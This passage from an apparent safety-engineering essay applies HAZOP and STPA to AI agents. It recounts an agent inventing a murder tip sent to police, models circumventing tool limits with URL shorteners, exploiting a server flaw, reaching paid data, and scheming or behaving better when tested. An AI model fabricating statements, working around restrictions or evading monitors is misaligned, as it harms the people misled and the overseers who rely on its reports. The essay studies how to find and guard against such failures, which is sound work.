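An analysis can still be useful without an estimate of how likely the agent is to misbehave. The restriction on write access prevents the payroll edit in both columns of the example, as long as the restriction holds. A team could therefore assume for each serious row that the agent deviates deliberately, and ask which safeguards would still work.

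### Different analysts and unsettled hazards

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which expose judgements to inspection but don't eliminate them. They also used a language model to generate about 250 specific causes and a separate instance to group them, and they call the results candidates, not a complete list. If two STPA teams can produce quite different lists, comparing one STPA with one HAZOP would provide little evidence about which method is better, so several teams would have to apply each method to the same agent.

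They do not rank their hazards, because public sources contain no data on how often such events happen inside a developer. Ranking them would require access to incident records and review workloads.

Researchers who write safety cases for AI disagree about how much such work can borrow from established industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think it can borrow a good deal. They criticise AI safety cases that rely mainly on tests at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want developers to identify hazards from the start, eliminate those they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. A hazard log would track this work for as long as the system is in use.

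They are more doubtful about numerical methods and mathematical proof for general-purpose models. They also acknowledge it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should look for. For example, they ask whether a badly specified goal is always a hazard, or only once it could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A HAZOP team could record the goal in either case and rate its severity separately, whereas an STPA analyst's answer would depend on which losses the analysis lists.

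Feakins and colleagues' worked example starts from two events that researchers had already named. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The other is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They show how to organise the evidence about these events, from training to monitoring after release, but not how a team would discover other events.

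They also mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to reduce the rate of scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. The developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. That is reasonable if the rate is as low in real use, but a model that schemes has a motive to behave better in tests.

Long (2026) is less confident. Long is a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, where Feakins and colleagues also work. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* argues that it isn't clear how to use these methods on advanced AI or whether they work, and that anyone who tries soon meets unsolved scientific problems. Long says these are the problems of agent foundations, the field that studies what agents are and how they pursue goals.

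Problems can begin with the choice of system boundary. Long explains that engineers usually draw it around the parts of the world that the designer controls. They may overlook risks they are responsible for if they draw it too small, or have to address risks they can't affect if they draw it too large. Carlucci and colleagues sensibly put the coding agent inside the company's boundary, but they set out to study whether the company controls it. Long also notes that safety arguments usually cover intended use and leave out adversarial use. A coding agent that deviates on purpose fits neither category well, since the engineer using it may be honest.

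Some findings can be addressed without a theory of agency. For example, a company can shorten the wait for approval or decide who may pause its coding agent. It is much harder to detect that the agent has become too capable for its safeguards, because a capability test is informative only if the agent performs as well as it can.

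## A browsing agent that filed a false police tip

On 18 July 2026, an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic was evaluating on live websites. The calendar agent's leak and the coding agent's company were invented, but this event happened. Guideword analysis can therefore be tested in hindsight by asking whether a HAZOP team that met before the evaluation could have put such a tip in its worksheet.

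### The task, the tip and the delay

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the agent's job was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a form for submitting tips about open cases.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the agent's instructions. The instructions barred the agent from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The agent wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page didn't describe a perpetrator. The agent also asked the police to get in touch, but Brinsa notes in *Safe, as They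 See It* (2026) that it left the name and contact fields blank.

A spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, and they found the tip in their records only then. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

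Anthropic had already described a weakness that probably contributed to the delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on 31 August, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts automatically afterwards. That summer, Anthropic had searched recent evaluations of unreleased models for agents that had escaped their test environments. The search would probably have missed the tip, because Haiku 4.5 had already been released and was supposed to be on the live web.

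Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes the tip alongside other incidents and calls their real-world impact "minimal". Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

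### Websites or actions as nodes

The guideword study below is a reconstruction made here. Its first decision is what to use as nodes.

The team couldn't have listed websites, the obvious choice of nodes, because the evaluation picked its pages at random. Anthropic could have drawn the pages first and given the team the list, but at Primatech's figure of two hours for a simple node, 1,000 pages would take 2,000 hours of meetings, or about a working year for everyone on the team. The pages could also change before the agent reached them.

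The agent's possible actions are easier to list than the pages it might visit. Most of them fall into a few classes, such as reading a page, filling in a form, submitting it, buying something and logging in. A team can use these classes as nodes, much as it could use the calendar agent's three tools, without knowing the pages in advance.

Each node still needs a design intent, and the task didn't supply one because the agent was supposed to make up its own example tasks. If it gave itself the task "send a tip about this case", sending a tip was what it intended. So the team would have to write down what Anthropic wanted from each class of action, whatever task the agent had chosen.

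IEC's advice to name a source and a destination for nodes that handle data would have helped here. For "submit", the team would have had to state where the entries come from and who receives them. The agent had no facts about the murder to report, and nobody could have named the recipients of forms on random pages. A careful team might have ruled out submission before using any guidewords.

If the team had continued, it might have written the intent as "send true entries, once, to an organisation that can safely ignore them". The table shows some rows the team could then have written for the five classes of action.

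| Action | Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Consequence | Did the instructions forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Number of visits | More | The agent loads a small site thousands of times | The site slows down for other visitors | No |
| Read | Instructions followed | As well as | The agent also obeys instructions hidden in the page | An outsider controls its next action | No |
| Fill in | Source of entries | Other than | The agent types in a real person's address | A stranger receives private data | Yes |
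| Fill in | Time of sending | Early | The site saves entries while the agent types | The operator receives a form that nobody submitted | No |
| Submit | Truthfulness | Other than | The agent presents something invented as fact | Someone acts on a false statement | No |
| Submit | Recipient | Other than | The form goes to people who have to take it seriously | Staff neglect real cases | No |
| Submit | Number of forms | More | The agent sends the same enquiry 50 times | Genuine enquiries wait longer | Only if this counts as destructive |
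| Submit | Effect | Reverse | The form cancels a booking instead of making one | A customer loses a reservation | Probably, as destructive |
| Buy | Payment | As well as | The agent compares prices and also places an order | Someone has to pay or arrange a refund | Yes |
| Log in | Identity | Other than | The agent enters another person's account | It can see or change private records | Yes |

Two rows cover the Philadelphia tip, one applying "other than" to truthfulness and the other applying it to the recipient. Neither row mentions murder or the police, and the team could write both rows without thinking of either subject.

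### The gap in the prohibitions

The instructions banned logging in and buying completely, but restricted submitting forms only when the result would be "destructive". Whoever wrote them had evidently considered what an agent might do with a form, but didn't address whether the contents were true or who would read them.

"Destructive" is also harder to apply than the other prohibitions. An agent can tell when it is about to pay for something, but it can't tell whether submitting a form is destructive without considering what happens after someone receives it. A false tip doesn't delete or break anything on the website, but it could waste a detective's time, so someone could argue that the instructions did cover it.

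A list of permitted actions, limited to reading pages and filling in forms, would have ruled out submitting them without anyone having to foresee a false tip. In August, Anthropic made a similar recommendation to outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests, asking them to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. Anthropic also follows these practices in its own cybersecurity evaluations, but the tip came from a different kind of test, six weeks before the recommendation.

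But better wording might not have been enough. Fortune describes a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Someone had apparently thought of that limit, and the model went past it. Fortune also reports that Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The tip doesn't seem to fit that description, since no restriction blocked the agent.

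Telling the agent that the websites are real may not be enough either. In its study of the earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. That was a different model on a more aggressive task, but for the two rows that match the tip, the team would still do better to recommend software that blocks submission than another sentence in the prompt. Such software wouldn't be trivial to build, because many websites send searches and form submissions in much the same way.

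### How much hindsight helped

Anyone who has read about the tip will find the right rows quickly. The whole reconstruction benefits from this hindsight, including the choice of "truthfulness" as a parameter and of which ten rows to print. Five classes of action, each with three parameters and eleven guidewords per parameter, give 165 combinations. A team working in June would have had to judge all of them with no sign that two mattered more than the rest.

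The result is somewhat more credible because IEC's questions about source and destination lead to the same two rows without any knowledge of Philadelphia, and they come from a standard published ten years before the event. But a team could have answered them carelessly, for example by entering "the web page" as the source and "the website" as the destination, and then moved on.

The other incidents in Anthropic's report allow a slightly fairer check, since the table wasn't built around them. They fall into three categories:

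- Claude reached data that a site offered only for a fee or to holders of an access token. A team could find this with "other than" applied to the source for "read", if the intent was to read public pages.
- Claude used URL shorteners, services that replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in its fetch tool. "Other than" applied to the address would suggest this, but only to a team that knew what the limits were and how a different address could avoid them.
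- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. None of the five classes includes this. The nearest is "submit" with "as well as", where an entry contains code that the server then runs, which a security engineer might think of and others probably wouldn't.

So the list of actions works fairly well for the first category, requires expert knowledge for the second and has no proper place for the third. This check is rough, because the incidents came from various tasks and the answers were again known in advance. A proper test would give the July task and instructions to several teams that hadn't heard of the incident, and count how many wrote a row about false statements. The same teams could review the prompt without guidewords too, since a sensible colleague might have asked "what if it submits something untrue?" without any method.

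### How likely and how serious

Even a team that wrote the right row would have had little idea how often the event would occur. The rate depends on how many pages have a sensitive form and how often the agent submits something false when it finds one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one page in 1,000 has such a form and that the agent sends a false statement on 1% of those pages. The probability is then one in 100,000 per page. For an evaluation of 100,000 pages, the chance of at least one false submission is

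1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A trial on 1,000 pages would have only about a 1% chance of showing such a case, so the team could easily conclude that the row didn't matter.

The team can use the row to decide what to measure. Testers can build a page with a fake tip line and run the agent on it several hundred times, rather than wait for it to come across a sensitive form. Developers already do something like this after an incident. Brinsa reports that Anthropic replayed the transcript of a cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, and newer models did so in 0 to 13%. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the original test, was more cautious about the improvement because the newer models also mention being evaluated far more often. An agent might likewise avoid a fake tip line because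 it recognises the page as a test.

Severity again depends on the setting, here mainly on who receives the form. If an agent tells a restaurant that it enjoyed a meal it never ate, it wastes a minute of the owner's time. A false sighting near a murder scene could strengthen the case against an innocent person, and a false report to a child-protection service could send a social worker to a family's home. Because the pages are random, the team can't predict which of these recipients the agent will reach. It could follow Wisakanto and colleagues and rate the row for a plausible recipient where the harm would be severe. Under the risk index used for Codex, a critical but remote hazard goes to senior managers, so with that rating they would have had to approve the evaluation before it started.

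The actual outcome is a poor basis for the rating. The harm was small because a junk mail filter stopped the tip, and Anthropic hadn't installed or tested that filter. A HAZOP team shouldn't list a safeguard it knows nothing about.

### Better analysis or a narrower environment

Anthropic's main immediate response was to narrow the test environment by suspending live internet access. Without it, an agent can't reach a police department, even if no one has thought of police tip forms. The suspension also covers the server commands and the URL shorteners, which the list of actions handled less well. This was probably the better remedy for an internal evaluation, since Anthropic can make its tests somewhat less realistic without taking anything away from customers.

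A less drastic change would have been to let the agent read live pages but block it from submitting anything. This would have stopped the tip and interfered less with the evaluation, but it might not have stopped an agent from reading data it was supposed to pay for. The URL shorteners show that an agent can sometimes get around a limit built into its tool, so the block would have to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

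Another option is to run the evaluation on saved copies of real pages, with forms that don't send anything to the real sites. The set of pages would then be fixed, which would give the evaluation the boundary that the July one lacked. A team could list the pages, sort them by type and examine the sensitive ones as nodes. But an agent may behave differently on copies than on the live web, where customers will use it.

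A closed environment itself needs analysis. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a partner's misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on that one layer of defence. A HAZOP team could treat the network connection as a node with the intent "no traffic leaves the test environment", apply the guideword "more", and recommend a check before each run, which Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

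The suspension also doesn't change the open web for anyone else. Several of the cases in Anthropic's report came from ordinary agent work inside the company. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said that clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures, but that Claude meets ambiguous and impossible tasks every day in real use. A customer who wants an agent to book a table or renew a parking permit has to let it submit forms, so neither a closed network nor a ban on submission would work there. The customer could instead require approval before each submission, with the recipient and exact text displayed. Approving many forms would become tedious, but a person who read the Philadelphia tip before it went out would have had a good chance of stopping it.

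Anthropic will need some analysis even for its own evaluations, because it plans to restore access once its monitoring catches "behaviors like these", and someone has to decide which behaviours count. The rows for classes of action could serve as a list of test cases. For each row, Anthropic could plant forms for that class of action on copied pages, have an agent submit them and count how many submissions the monitor stops. If the monitor stopped all of 300 submissions, the miss rate for that row would probably be below 1%, by the same calculation as for the clinical notes. A monitor that caught invented restaurant reviews might still miss an invented witness statement, so the forms would have to be addressed to very different kinds of recipients.
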